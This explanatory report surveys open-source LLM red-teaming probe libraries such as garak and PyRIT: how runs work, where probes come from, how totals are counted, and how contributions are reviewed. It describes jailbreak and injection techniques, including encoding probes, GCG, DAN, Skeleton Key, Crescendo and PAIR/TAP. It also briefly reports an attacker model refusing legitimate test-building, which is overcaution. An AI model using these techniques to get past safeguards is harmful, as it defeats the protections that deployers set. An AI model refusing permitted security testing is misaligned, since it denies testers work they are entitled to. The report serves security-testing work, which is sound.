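# Community-built probe libraries for testing the security of large language models: how they grow and what they cover

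## What a shared probe library contains and where the main ones came from

A shared probe library is an open-source collection of attacks on language models, along with the code that runs them and scores the replies. The attacks are packaged as probes, each of which sends one or more adversarial inputs to a model to check for one kind of failure, such as repeating passages from its training data. Anyone can download a library, run it against a model or an application that uses one, and get a list of the probes that succeeded. The best known libraries are NVIDIA's garak, Microsoft's PyRIT, and Promptfoo, which OpenAI bought in 2026.

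These libraries are based on red teaming, a term that computer security took from warfare. It means attacking a system to expose its weak points. Red teamers attack a language model mostly by writing to it, usually in a chat, to draw out behaviour that its owner does not want. According to NVIDIA's summary of a study of red teamers, they work by hand, in teams and without malice, to find a model's limits. A library that runs attacks automatically therefore covers only the part of the job that somebody has already worked out.

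Until 2023, attacks on language models were hard to share. Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024), in *garak*, describe red teams that picked up their methods on Twitter and Discord, or waited for academics to publish code with their papers. Much of that code needed heavy rework before it would run against any other model. Language model testers had no common attack library like the one already available for image systems. Model owners also update their models while people are using them, sometimes from one day to the next, so testers have to rerun attacks because earlier results may no longer hold. Having the attacks as code makes this much less tedious than repeating them by hand.

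Derczynski and colleagues modelled garak on Nmap, a program from 1997 that sends packets to the machines on a network and works out from the responses which services are running there. Garak sends prompts instead of packets. They also compare it to Metasploit, a shared collection of working exploits to which outsiders contribute, which is the closer parallel for how a library grows. In December 2024 the project's front page, NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*, still had the line "it's nmap for LLMs". By June 2026 NVIDIA claimed only that garak does "somewhat similar things" to nmap and Metasploit. The softer wording seems right because, as Microsoft pointed out when announcing PyRIT, the same attack on traditional software tends to give the same result each time, while a generative system can answer the same input in different ways.

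### One run, step by step

Suppose somebody wants to know whether a chatbot will decode scrambled text. The test phrase is the meaningless "zorb wimple tack", scrambled with ROT13. This moves every letter thirteen places along the alphabet, giving "mbeo jvzcyr gnpx". The steps below follow garak's *Key Concepts and Classes*, but the replies and scores are invented.

The probe runs first, taking its settings (which phrases and which encodings) and returning a prompt, here a request to decode "mbeo jvzcyr gnpx". It also stores the plain phrase so that the scoring step can check the response against it. In garak, all of this goes into one object, the attempt, which passes through the rest of the run and collects the results.

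An optional transform, called a buff in garak and a converter in PyRIT, can then rewrite the prompt. It takes an attempt and returns one or more altered versions. Some transforms paraphrase the prompt, others translate it, and garak's Base64 buff encodes it. Lopez Munoz, Minnich and colleagues (2024) explain in *PyRIT* that their tool keeps the original text beside the rewritten one, so that someone reading the records later can tell what the test was about. The chatbot run uses no transform.

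The prompt then goes to the connector, the code that logs in to the service hosting the model, sends the text, tries again if the connection fails and returns the reply. Connectors are called "generators" in garak and "targets" in PyRIT. PyRIT's connectors can also send an email or place text on a website that a model may later read.

The target, the model or application under test, receives the request and returns text. A tester can learn little from one reply, so garak sends each prompt several times, ten by default according to NVIDIA's front page. For example, seven replies might contain "zorb wimple tack", two might contain only "zorb wimple", and one might be a polite refusal.

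The detector receives the attempt, now with ten replies in it, and returns ten scores. In garak's decoding detectors, a score of 0.0 means no hit and 1.0 means the attack worked. The developers pair garak's encoding probes with a strict detector that requires the exact text and add a looser one that accepts part of it. In the example, the strict detector would count seven hits and the looser one nine.

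The last step is reporting, in which a component called the evaluator takes the scores and returns pass and fail counts for each pair of probe and detector. The attack success rate, the share of attempts that the detector counts as successful, is 70% with the strict detector and 90% with the looser one on the same ten replies. A garak run also produces a full log of every prompt, reply and score, plus a shorter "hit log" of the successes. Another component, the harness, coordinates the run by starting the probes and passing their output to the right detectors.

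Decoding nonsense is not a security failure, but the real encoding probes carry slurs and snippets of malicious web code by default. A model that decodes and repeats these has produced text that a filter on plain input might have stopped. Even then, Derczynski and colleagues argue, it has failed only if its owner has a policy against the output. A pass can also mislead. NVIDIA's front page reports that ChatGPT is much more susceptible to encoded prompts than text-babbage-001, an older GPT-3 variant. The older model probably did better because it could not decode most of them. garak's *FAQ* answers "No" to the question of whether the results have scientific validity. It says that a higher pass rate is better within one probe, but that scores from different probes are not comparable.

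The same test can appear in more than one library. Microsoft's *Garak Scenarios* documents PyRIT's version of garak's encoding probes, which includes 17 encodings. PyRIT reuses garak's attack idea and default data but supplies its own connector and scorer. A sample run against GPT-4o shows a 90% success rate over 21 attempts. The run used only one dataset entry, so it demonstrates how the software works but provides very little evidence about GPT-4o.

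### Static and adaptive probes

The chatbot test uses a static probe, which sends a fixed list of prompts. Because everyone who runs it sends the same prompts, it is useful for checking whether a new version of a model has become worse at something. But Derczynski and colleagues describe testing to a set plan as brittle. A fixed list covers a tiny part of what people could type, and once it is public, developers can train their models against it.

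An adaptive probe writes or changes its prompts during the run, usually with the help of another model. To build garak's first adaptive probe, Derczynski and colleagues ran a toxicity detector on red-teaming dialogues published by the AI company Anthropic and kept the exchanges that ended in a toxic reply. They then trained GPT-2, a small language model, to produce the human side of those exchanges. During a run, the trained model receives the target's last reply and generates the next message.

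The attacker drew toxic text from every model tested, from 1.0% of replies for GPT-3.5 and 2.9% for GPT-4 up to 26.7% for OPT 6.7B, an open model. The trial was small. The paper reports ten dialogues per model in one place and twenty in another, with five replies in each, so the GPT-3.5 figure amounts to about one toxic reply and the difference between it and GPT-4 is not meaningful. Derczynski and colleagues also note that the Anthropic dialogues were already out of date, because developers had used them to train models not to give such answers. Their remedy is to save successful attacks from garak runs and retrain the attacker on those. As of June 2026, NVIDIA still described this probe as a prototype.

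PyRIT's developers, Lopez Munoz and colleagues, focused more on long conversations with a stronger attacker. They tested PyRIT on Gandalf, a game from the security company Lakera in which a chatbot guards a password through ten levels of increasing difficulty. GPT-4o wrote the attacks, a detector built for the game checked each reply for a password, and GPT-4o then used the conversation so far to write its next attempt. It obtained the passwords for levels 1 to 4. The task was easier because Gandalf kept no memory of earlier messages and so could not detect a sustained attack.

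Two adaptive runs don't send the same prompts, so a higher success rate may mean that the target has become weaker, or that the attacker happened to find better prompts or used a newer model. Adaptive runs also add the cost of running the attacking model and often a judge model, a language model that serves as the detector.

### Where the main projects came from

Leon Derczynski, a researcher in natural language processing, started garak in spring 2023. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, dates the repository to 10 May 2023 and lists an earlier address under his personal account on the code-hosting site GitHub. He released garak in June 2023 under the GPL, a licence that requires anyone who distributes a modified version to publish its source code on the same terms. By the time of the June 2024 paper, the licence was Apache 2.0, which lets companies build closed-source products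 on the code. The paper lists contributors from NVIDIA, two universities and a start-up. The project moved to NVIDIA's GitHub account in November 2024, though the copyright line on its front page still names Derczynski.

PyRIT came from Microsoft, which had released Counterfit in 2021 to automate attacks on classical machine-learning systems such as image classifiers. When Microsoft's red team turned to generative systems in 2022, Counterfit was no longer suitable, because the attacks worked on different principles and the team now had to look for harmful or unfounded content as well as security holes. The engineers wrote one-off scripts, kept the useful features, and published the result as PyRIT on 22 February 2024, crediting garak among the earlier work. Microsoft says that in one exercise on a Copilot product, PyRIT let the team generate several thousand malicious prompts and score the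 replies in hours instead of weeks, but it has not published a comparison. It also says that PyRIT does not replace manual red teaming.

Promptfoo came from application developers. It started as an open-source tool for comparing prompts and models. Ian Webster and Michael D'Angelo founded a company around it in 2024, with red teaming as the main use. The company followed an open-core model, in which the basic tool is open source and customers pay for extra features or hosted services.

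Several other projects overlap with these three. Giskard, an open-source library from the company of the same name, builds tests as conversations with checks on individual turns. CyberSecEval is Meta's set of benchmarks for cybersecurity risks, including insecure code written by models. DeepTeam, from Confident AI, is a red-teaming framework in Python. Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard also scans the software around a model for known vulnerabilities. *Augustus* (2026), from the security firm Praetorian, is a scanner written in Go with probe names in garak's style.

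The garak version in the table comes from *Garak Assess*, a review by the consultancy Rubinlake that cites the project's release page. The PyRIT version comes from the *pyrit* page on DepScope, a third-party package index, as it stood in April 2026, so a newer version may well exist.

| Project | Steward | Licence | Latest release with a date |
|---|---|---|---|
| garak | NVIDIA | Apache 2.0 | 0.17.0, September 2026 |
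| PyRIT | Microsoft | MIT | 0.13.0, listed in April 2026 |
| Promptfoo | OpenAI | MIT | not confirmed |
| Augustus | Praetorian | Apache 2.0 | 0.14.8, July 2026 |

### Licence, contribution and control

People describe these projects as "open" or "community-built", but an open licence only determines what anyone may do with a copy. Apache 2.0 and MIT allow nearly any use, including selling it. According to Open Core Ventures' *HTTPS for AI*, an investor's announcement, a company also named Garak offers hosted security scanning built on the open-source tool. The licence also permits a fork, a copy that others can develop separately.

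Open contribution means that outsiders may propose changes to the official version. They do this by submitting a pull request, a proposed change, for review. garak's documentation credits one encoding probe to a user named Nakul-Rajpal and two more to "Wally#3422". Microsoft points newcomers to a contributor guide and to open tasks labelled "help wanted". No licence requires any of this. A company could publish a library under MIT and accept no outside code, and a project can restrict which contributions it accepts without changing its licence, as Inspect Evals, a collection of model evaluations, later did.

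Shared control would mean that people outside the company that runs the project help decide who becomes a maintainer (a person with the right to accept changes into the official version), which changes go in, and what happens to the project's name and licence. There is much less sign of that. Lopez Munoz and colleagues wrote in 2024 that they had accepted all external contributions to PyRIT, but the decisions were made by Microsoft's team. The home page of NVIDIA's *garak* credits updates to "both NVIDIA and the community" and names only NVIDIA as the backer. Rubinlake also cites a commitment by NVIDIA to keep garak under Apache 2.0. Users have reason to welcome that commitment, but it also shows that they rely on NVIDIA for future versions.

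The right to fork limits what a steward can do. If NVIDIA or OpenAI took a library in a direction its users disliked, the users could continue from the code published so far, under the license they received it with. However, they would lose the project's official release channel and, unless the maintainers joined them, the people who know how to review a new probe. That might be tolerable for finished software, but a probe library constantly needs new attacks, and a fork would have to persuade contributors to send them to it instead.

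## Where new probes come from and how fast the collections grow

Developers add new attacks to the libraries in four ways. They reimplement attacks from research papers, copy prompts that people have shared online, import whole datasets from other projects, and include techniques that a company's own security researchers have found.

### Four sources of attacks

garak's PromptInject probes came from a 2022 paper by Perez and Ribeiro. They test whether a user's text can make an application abandon its task and print a phrase of the attacker's choosing. Derczynski and colleagues also took two automatic attacks from papers of 2023. GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient) adds a string of odd characters to a harmful request. It starts with an arbitrary string, uses the model's gradients to estimate which replacements would make a compliant answer more likely, keeps the best one and repeats. This requires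 access to the model's weights, but the finished strings often work on other models too. AutoDAN evolves readable jailbreak prompts by recombining and rewriting older ones.

Reimplementation can be quick. The AutoDAN paper appeared in October 2023, and Derczynski and colleagues released garak 0.9.0.10 on 20 December with AutoDAN as its one new probe, according to release notes republished by Safety CLI, a software security company. But the library version may do less than the original. In NVIDIA's *Probe Reference*, the full list of garak's probes, GCG and AutoDAN each have a version that runs the search and a "cached" version that sends strings generated earlier. Only the cached versions are on by default, presumably because the search is slow and expensive. As a result, users usually get a static probe even when the attack in the paper was adaptive.

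The best-known prompts from online communities are the "DAN" family, short for "Do Anything Now". They tell a chatbot to play a character with no rules. People kept rewriting the prompt as models learned to refuse it, and garak has seven of the numbered versions, from 6.0 to 11.0, plus a larger set of jailbreaks found "in the wild". PyRIT's developers also copied community prompts, which takes much less work than reimplementing an algorithm. According to ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of pyrit*, they used version 0.7.0 to add the prompts that a well-known jailbreaker called Pliny had posted in a public repository.

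Importing datasets adds the most material at once. PyRIT 0.5.0 added nine, including HarmBench, AdvBench and WMDP. HarmBench and AdvBench consist mainly of harmful requests that a model should refuse. WMDP has multiple-choice questions that measure dangerous knowledge of biology, chemistry and hacking. PyRIT has functions that download such datasets from their original publishers. These datasets mostly supply goals (what the attacker wants from the model) rather than new ways of achieving them, so importing them can add thousands of prompts to a library without adding any new techniques.

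Two of PyRIT's techniques came from Microsoft's own security researchers. Skeleton Key, added in version 0.3.0, tries to persuade a model that its rules don't apply to the current user. Crescendo, added in 0.4.0, starts a conversation with harmless questions and escalates gradually, relying on the model's tendency to stay consistent with its earlier replies. Microsoft's researchers also published Crescendo as a paper, so it counts as both in-house work and published research.

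Some attacks never enter the shared collection, so a count of garak's official probes won't include them. 0DIN, a bug bounty programme for generative AI that Mozilla started, offers downloadable packs that add its own disclosed jailbreaks to garak. 0DIN's *Probes* describes these packs as extensions to existing tools.

### The same attacks in several libraries

All the projects draw on the same public sources, so their collections overlap. Do Not Answer, a set of questions that a responsible model should refuse, is in both garak and PyRIT. garak divides it into five probes and PyRIT treats it as one dataset, so adding the two projects' totals would count one set of questions as six items.

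Techniques overlap as well. In PAIR, an attacking model writes a prompt, reads the target's reply and tries to improve the prompt. TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning) does this along several branches and drops the weak ones. garak and PyRIT include both techniques. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes a toolkit from the security company Dreadnode that also includes both, along with some of PyRIT's transforms. Even within one library, two names can refer to nearly the same technique. In version 0.5.2, PyRIT's developers rewrote PAIR as a special case of TAP.

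The overlap between the projects is hard to measure because they classify the same technique differently. For example, putting a harmful request into the past tense is a probe in garak and a converter in PyRIT, and Skeleton Key is an attack in PyRIT and a transform in Dreadnode's toolkit. Matching names would find some duplicates, but somebody would have to read the code and prompts to find the rest. Nobody seems to have published a count of distinct attacks across the main libraries, and adding up their advertised totals would certainly give too high a number.

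### Why published totals disagree

Descriptions of garak gave its size as "nearly 120" probes in 2024, 33 categories in a 2025 paper and 37 or more modules in 2026. The later figures are lower because they count different things, not because garak shrank.

Garak's encoding attacks can be counted as one module, 15 probes, or well over a thousand prompts. The module has a probe class (a separate piece of code that a user can run) for each encoding, such as Base64 or Morse. Each class sends many prompts. An example on garak's front page shows 840 replies for one probe, which means 84 prompts at the default ten replies each.

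NVIDIA's list, from documentation release 25.9.0 (September 2025, judging by the release number), contains 156 probe classes in 30 modules. Of these, 28 are "Full" versions of shorter probes in the list, two exist only to test garak, and one is a template for other probes. Excluding them leaves 125, which still includes the cached duplicates and the seven numbered DANs. NVIDIA marks 76 of the 156 as default, so garak's probe count at that release could reasonably be given as 156, 125 or 76.

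The table on the front page is an unreliable measure of growth because it is incomplete. It listed 20 modules in December 2024 and 21 in June 2026, but it leaves out the module for latent injection, in which the attacker hides instructions inside a document that the model has to process. That module existed by October 2024 and had 17 classes in the fuller list.

Outside counts need similar care. A list collected by Ecosyste.ms gives garak "37+ probe modules". Praetorian, which makes the rival scanner Augustus, has a comparison table on pkg.go.dev, an index of Go software. One row lists more than 160 "probe types" for garak, more than 210 for Augustus, and "119 plugins + 36 strategies" for Promptfoo. A Promptfoo plugin generates test cases for one type of risk, and a strategy changes how the tool delivers them, so these numbers can't be compared directly with counts of garak's classes.

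| Count for garak | Unit | Date | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | modules | June 2026 | front page by NVIDIA, incomplete |
| 30 | modules | September 2025 | full list by NVIDIA |
| 37+ | modules | July 2026 | third-party list on Ecosyste.ms |
| 156 | probe classes | September 2025 | full list by NVIDIA |
| 160+ | "probe types" | July 2026 | Praetorian's table on pkg.go.dev |

### How fast the collections grow

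There is no good published series that measures garak's growth in a single unit. If "nearly 120" in 2024 and "160+" in July 2026 both refer to probe classes, the collection grew by about 30% up to September 2025 and then hardly at all. I would not put much weight on this estimate, since three different parties produced the figures and a competitor may not keep its table up to date. A proper series would be easy to make by installing each old version of garak and counting the probes with its listing command.

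Garak's release notes show that a version with many changes does not necessarily contain many new attacks. Of the six new plugins that Safety CLI lists for garak 0.10.0 (October 2024), four were connectors or updates to connectors, one was a detector, and one added a probe. Version 0.12.0 added audio probes, according to the copy of its notes on SourceForge (2025), but the other two entries under "new plugins" reorganised existing plugins.

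PyRIT's notes are detailed enough to track additions over time. The table below counts new converters and newly imported outside datasets. It leaves out updates to existing converters, as well as five template converters built for PyRIT's fuzzer, which mutates jailbreak templates.

| PyRIT version | New converters | New outside datasets |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3.0 | 13 | 0 |
| 0.4.0 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.5.0 to 0.5.2 | 12 | 9 |
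| 0.6.0 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.7.0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.8.0 to 0.8.1 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.9.0 | 2 | 1 |

Of the 37 converters, 29 arrived by version 0.5.0. Later releases came much closer together, so the eight converters added afterwards do not necessarily mean that growth slowed. ecosyste.ms gives only rounded ages, listing versions 0.7.0, 0.8.0 and 0.8.1 as "11 months" old and 0.9.0 as "10 months" old. The notes therefore support a count per release but not a reliable count per month, and the series stops well before the version current in 2026. Promptfoo has no series, because the only figure for it is the one from Praetorian.

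### Growth by combination

A library can also produce more tests without anyone having a new idea. If it has *a* attacks, *t* transforms and *g* goals, and every combination is possible, then:

number of tests = *a* × *t* × *g*

With three attacks, five transforms and 68 goals, there are 3 × 5 × 68 = 1,020 possible tests. Another transform adds 3 × 68 = 204 tests, even if it is only another encoding. Another attack adds 5 × 68 = 340, while another goal adds only 3 × 5 = 15. A developer can therefore raise the number of possible tests quickly by writing a simple transform, and importing a large dataset has a big effect in a library that already has many attacks.

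Software design encourages this. Safety CLI's notes show that in garak 0.10.0, Derczynski separated payloads (the content an attack tries to get through) from the probes that deliver them, so the same encoding probe can carry any content. The design is sensible, and it means the number of possible tests depends less and less on the number of attack ideas.

Dreadnode's toolkit takes this furthest. Dheekonda and colleagues give it more than 45 attacks and more than 450 transforms. With the same 68 goals, that makes 45 × 450 × 68, or about 1.4 million combinations, and applying transforms in sequence would add more. Fewer of these are useful tests, since some attacks only work on image classifiers and some transforms only on audio or video, but there are still too many for anyone to run by hand or to read all the results.

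### The Dreadnode study

Dheekonda and colleagues built an agent on top of this toolkit. An operator describes a goal in ordinary language, and the agent writes a Python script that selects and combines the attacks, runs the script and summarises the results. In May 2026 they published a trial against Llama Scout, a model that Meta released in April 2025. The trial used 68 goals covering harmful content and bias. The three attacks were TAP, Crescendo and GAP, a relative of TAP that organises its attempts as a graph. The five transform variants were Skeleton Key framing, role play, a change of language, Base64 and no transform.

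The agent ran 674 attacks, about two thirds of the 1,020 combinations, in roughly three hours, and the operator wrote no code. Each attack could send several prompts, for a total of 7,727 trials. This convincingly demonstrates the agent's throughput, which a person working by hand probably could not have matched.

The headline success rate of 85% is less solid. It matches 573 "findings" out of 674 attacks, but the same table classes only 401 attacks (59.5%) as full jailbreaks and 20 as partial ones. The other 253 were refusals. There are 152 more findings than full or partial jailbreaks, and exactly 152 findings are rated "low" severity. The 85% therefore seems to include 152 attacks counted elsewhere as refusals. Without them, the success rate is 62.5%.

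The rates for individual attacks also don't match the overall rate of 85%. Dheekonda and colleagues report 100% for Crescendo, 100% for GAP and 96% for TAP, which can't average 85% however many runs each attack had. Perhaps the individual rates count a goal as broken if any of its five variants worked, but the paper does not explain the discrepancy. Another problem is that the same model, Kimi K2, both wrote the attacks and judged the replies.

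The results also show that combining the same goals with different transforms can add little new information. The 573 findings come from 68 goals, an average of more than eight per goal. Attacks succeeded 80% of the time without a transform and 75% of the time with Base64. Eight reports that a model will write the same phishing email are mostly evidence of one weakness, although a Base64 result can still show whether the model handles encoded text differently.

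Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* also points out that a high success rate against one mid-size open model from 2025 is weak evidence about current frontier systems. The trial used a small part of the toolkit, and its authors say a full assessment would take days. Dheekonda confirmed that he had not coordinated disclosure with Meta before publication, although the paper reproduces harmful outputs word for word. He had not checked whether later versions of the model fixed the problems.

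### Should an agent choose the attacks?

The larger claim is that the catalogues are now too large for their users to choose from, so an agent should choose instead. The problem of size is plausible for toolkits like PyRIT and Dreadnode's, where the operator has to assemble attacks, transforms and scorers, because few people will know what 450 transforms do. The case is weaker for garak, which runs a default selection and has let users select probes by risk category since version 0.9.0.10. NVIDIA's *Selecting Probes* also recommends using garak's importance tiers to pick a small representative sample. In the September 2025 list, 45 of the 156 classes were in the top tier. Fourteen of the 19 classes in the DAN module were in the bottom tier, so a user can safely ignore much of the apparent clutter.

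The evidence for the second half is thin. Dheekonda and colleagues cite an earlier study by Mulla and colleagues of 214,271 attack attempts by 1,674 people, in which automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%. That supports automation, but automation includes simple scripts. In the Llama Scout trial, the agent covered most of a small grid, which a loop could have done without choosing anything. Dheekonda and colleagues say the agent picked the three attacks and the transforms itself, but they did not compare its picks with an expert's. They also did not time a human team on the same goals, so the claim that the agent compresses "weeks to hours" has no measured baseline.

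An agent also leaves gaps in coverage. Dheekonda told Help Net Security that the underlying model sometimes refuses to build a legitimate test because it judges the operator's goal harmful, especially on subjects such as self-harm or chemical and biological weapons. These are among the subjects where testers most need coverage. He also said that skilled people still do better on novel exploits and on attack surfaces with little history. However, the agent saves its work as an ordinary script, so an operator can inspect its choices and rerun the same tests.

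A fair trial would compare equal numbers of prompts chosen by the agent, by a human expert and at random, and count the distinct weaknesses each set reveals. If the agent's choices did not clearly beat the random ones, the catalogue's size would be a reason to prune it rather than to have another model choose from it.

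## How a contribution is reviewed and who makes most of them

Anyone with a GitHub account can propose a probe, but a maintainer must accept it before it enters the official library. The written rules mostly cover whether the code runs and where it came from. Reviewers judge the quality of the attack themselves, and garak's few reviewers also write most of its code.

### One proposed probe, step by step

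Suppose a user finds that a chatbot can read words written backwards, turning "broz elpmiw kcat" into "zorb wimple tack", and wants to add a probe for this to garak. The steps in this example follow garak's contributor guide as of August 2026.

A contributor first checks the project's issues, a public list of bugs and planned work. If nobody has listed the idea, garak's *going further* asks for a new issue with a description of the vulnerability and some example prompts. If the idea is already on the list of tasks for newcomers, the contributor leaves a note to claim it, so that two people don't write the same probe. The maintainers also recommend contacting them before starting, so that nobody spends a week on work they would reject.

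The next step is to check that the idea is within the project's scope. Backwards text should pass easily, because an attacker could use it to get a request past a filter.

The contributor then copies the repository and writes the probe, which contains prompts and descriptive fields. The fields listed in garak's *Writing a Probe* include a link to a paper or other description, the language, the goal, and tags that place the probe in a taxonomy. One field for choosing detectors defaults to "always.Fail" to signal that the author forgot to fill it in.

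New code also needs its own tests, small programs that check that it behaves as intended. The maintainers merge a pull request only if all of garak's tests pass, so that a new probe doesn't break an old one. In their guide to extending garak, the developers suggest quickly checking that a new probe's code runs from start to finish by running it against a blank model, which always returns an empty reply, with a detector that passes everything.

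Each commit (a saved set of changes) must end with a "Signed-off-by" line giving the contributor's name and email address. By convention in open-source projects, this line certifies that the contributor has the right to submit the code. The maintainers also recommend, but don't require, a cryptographic signature, which makes it harder to submit code in somebody else's name.

The contributor can now open the pull request, explaining what the change adds, how it works and where any borrowed code or data came from. The maintainers discuss the code with the contributor and may edit it. They warn that it is hard to merge code they don't understand if they can't reach its author. They say they review "almost all" pull requests, but don't say whether the rest are merged without review or get no answer. If they accept the probe, the contributor's name appears in the project's credits from the next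 release.

### What review can miss

None of these steps establishes that the attack is new. A contributor could complete them all without learning that PyRIT, for example, already has an attack called FlipAttack that works by reversing text. The written rules also don't require evidence that the attack still works on any current model, and the suggested trial uses a model that returns nothing. No step measures how often the detector is wrong about real replies. A good reviewer may well ask about all of this.

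A probe that passes the tests may still fail to run. Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / NVIDIA/garak issues and pull requests*, a list from early 2025, includes a user's report that garak's PAIR probe stopped with an error because one part of the code passed another a setting it did not accept. The same user then submitted a fix.

A fault is worse when it produces no visible error. PyRIT 0.7.0 added a function for importing a dataset called ALERT, but the function loaded only one category of prompts even when users asked for both. Their results looked normal but came from fewer prompts than they had requested. Another contributor fixed this in version 0.8.0, according to the release notes on ecosyste.ms.

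### garak's two scope rules

The maintainers describe garak as "a security toolkit rather than a content safety or bias toolkit". Under this rule, a set of questions that tests whether a model stereotypes nurses as women would be out of scope. A new list of harmful requests with no technique for getting a model to answer them would probably be out of scope too. A probe that hides instructions in a document is in scope because it lets an attacker turn an application against its user.

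The existing collection doesn't follow the rule very closely. It includes the Do Not Answer questions, a sample of prompts that tend to produce toxic text, and a test for slurs. In late 2024, Derczynski himself opened issues for probes that would draw out disinformation and illegal content. Under the rule, the scope is only "primarily" security, which leaves some room for exceptions, but newcomers can't tell from the existing probes what the maintainers will accept.

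The second rule is that garak is for discovery, not benchmarking. A benchmark is a fixed test for comparing models, and changing its questions spoils the comparison. garak's maintainers say they are comfortable with "moving targets". They can replace a probe's prompts when somebody finds better ones, and are unlikely to be persuaded by the objection that last year's scores will no longer be comparable. In garak's user guide, the developers say they expect the same target's scores to fall gradually as the community adds and improves probes. A company that uses garak to track its chatbot over time therefore has to stay on one version. Otherwise it can't tell whether a lower score is due to a weaker chatbot or stronger probes.

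### The rules at PyRIT and Promptfoo

PyRIT's process is similar. In its contributor guide, Microsoft recommends opening an issue first, which can save people from working on a pull request that the team cannot accept. Every pull request has to pass the automated tests. A maintainer then checks that the contributor has added or updated tests and documentation. These checks also don't cover whether the attack works.

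Microsoft is more explicit than garak's maintainers about who can accept contributions. Only a maintainer can merge a change to PyRIT, and the guide defines a maintainer as a member of Microsoft's AI Red Team. As written, this rule prevents outsiders from accepting other people's work, however long they have contributed.

PyRIT also accepts material that garak's first rule would probably exclude. Version 0.8.0 added a dataset on social bias and another, DarkBench, on manipulative behaviour by chatbots. Promptfoo also accepts outside changes through pull requests on GitHub.

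### How concentrated the work is

Judging by their contributor totals, garak, PyRIT and Promptfoo all look like broad efforts. Suphi Cankurt's *Garak* (2026), an entry in a directory of security tools, listed 71 contributors to garak in February 2026, and Trendshift's *NVIDIA/garak* (2026) listed 99 by 16 November 2026. Cankurt's entry on PyRIT listed 117 contributors, and Promptfoo had more than 248 in March 2026.

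A total counts everybody once, whether they corrected a spelling mistake or wrote half the program. Ecosyste.ms publishes a measure that does take account of this:

spread score = 1 − (commits by the most active person ÷ all commits)

A score near 0 means that one person made nearly all the commits. In Ecosyste.ms' record for garak, 28 people had made 1,287 commits and the score was 0.264. The most active person had therefore made about 947 commits, or 74% of them. The average across all 28 people was 46 commits, but the other 27 averaged under 13.

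Ecosyste.ms last updated this record in May 2025, but the commit count is undated and probably older. Cankurt reported more than 3,500 commits in February 2026. If the count were from May 2025, the project would have gained over 2,200 commits in nine months after fewer than 1,300 in its first two years, which seems unlikely.

Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / NVIDIA / garak issue stats*, a newer snapshot from about the end of July 2025, lists 176 pull requests by 35 people. It covers only part of the project's history. Derczynski opened 76 of the pull requests and Jeffrey Martin, another author of the garak paper, opened 38, which together make up 65%. The four listed maintainers opened 125, or 71%. Of the 35 people, 22 opened just one each.

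The same formula gives a score of 0.57 for these pull requests. This suggests that the work had spread out since the commit count, although a pull request can contain many commits, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable. Much of the shift seems to have been from Derczynski to the other maintainers.

Derczynski also opened 262 of the 318 issues in the snapshot. Some of these are his own to-do items, but he still wrote most of the official list of what garak should test next, so newcomers who pick a task from it are working on his priorities.

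Outside contributions also take reviewers' time. Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / leondz / garak issue stats*, from about autumn 2024, lists 138 pull requests by 16 people, with an average of 4 days to close. By July 2025 the average had risen to 21 days, and comments per pull request had risen from 0.91 to 1.73. More newcomers would explain both changes, because their code usually needs more discussion. But around the same time the maintainers began closing inactive pull requests automatically, and closing a batch of old ones would also raise the average time to close.

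Some proposals waited much longer. Two proposals from one contributor, for Arabic versions of garak's DAN and Do Not Answer probes, were still open two months after they were submitted. A reviewer who can't read Arabic would have trouble judging either.

The maintainers still merge changes in bursts. Trendshift counted 45 merged pull requests between 17 September and 16 November 2026, with none in the first fifteen days and eleven on 6 November.

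### What the changes consist of

The table below classifies every change in five sets of release notes. The notes for garak 0.9.0.10 come from Safety CLI, those for garak 0.12.0 from SourceForge, and those for PyRIT from ecosyste.ms. "Attacks" includes probes, transforms, jailbreak templates and imported datasets. "Other" covers tests, packaging, reporting and the reorganisation of existing code.

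| Release | Attacks | Detectors | Connectors | Fixes | Documentation | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| garak 0.9.0.10 (December 2023) | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 9 | 16 |
| garak 0.12.0 (July 2025) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 11 | 24 |
| PyRIT 0.8.0 (about spring 2025) | 6 | 0 | 1 | 11 | 4 | 12 | 34 |
| PyRIT 0.8.1 (about spring 2025) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 11 |
| PyRIT 0.9.0 (about spring 2025) | 5 | 3 | 1 | 13 | 5 | 10 | 37 |

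Only 15 of the 122 changes, or 12%, added attacks. Keeping the software working took far more of the effort, and contributor totals include everyone who helped with that. The labels on garak's pull requests are consistent with this. Of the 176 in the July 2025 snapshot, 26 were labeled "probes" and five "new plugin", though many had no label.

Derczynski wrote 13 of the 16 changes in the 2023 garak release. In the 2025 release he wrote 8 of 24, but the four maintainers together wrote 21. One of them, Erick Galinkin, contributed the only new attack material, a set of audio probes.

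In the three PyRIT releases, 25 people made 82 changes, and the most active of them made 14. First-time contributors made 20 of the changes, and six of those added attacks, compared with six of the other 62. Newcomers' changes were therefore about three times as likely to add attacks as those of regular developers.

It is harder to tell how many of these people were outsiders. Microsoft staff made at least 31 of the 82 PyRIT changes, based on account names that match three people who wrote the company's PyRIT paper. Most of the other account names don't reveal an employer, and a first-time contributor may be a new Microsoft employee. It is also unclear whether the two people outside garak's maintainer list who wrote the remaining three changes in version 0.12.0 were outsiders.

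Five releases are a small sample, and none is from 2026, although Rubinlake's *Garak Evaluar* lists three garak releases between May and September of that year. Release notes also omit contributions that the maintainers rejected. The percentages measure the number of changes, not the amount of work, so a one-line correction counts as much as a new dataset.

### Pull requests written by AI

Coding agents can now write and submit a change without a person typing any of the code. Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026), in *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, studied how such submissions fare. Their data come from open-source projects in general, not from probe libraries, and end in August 2025. They started with 33,596 pull requests by five coding agents in projects with more than 100 GitHub stars, searched for security terms, and used a Gemini model to remove false matches,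 which left 675 pull requests.

Maintainers had merged 354 of these (52%) and closed 219 (32%) without merging them. The other 102 were still open. Reviews were usually quick. Pull requests closed after a median of 0.9 days if their commit messages explained both what had changed and why, and 1.5 days otherwise. The mean was over four days in both groups because a minority took much longer.

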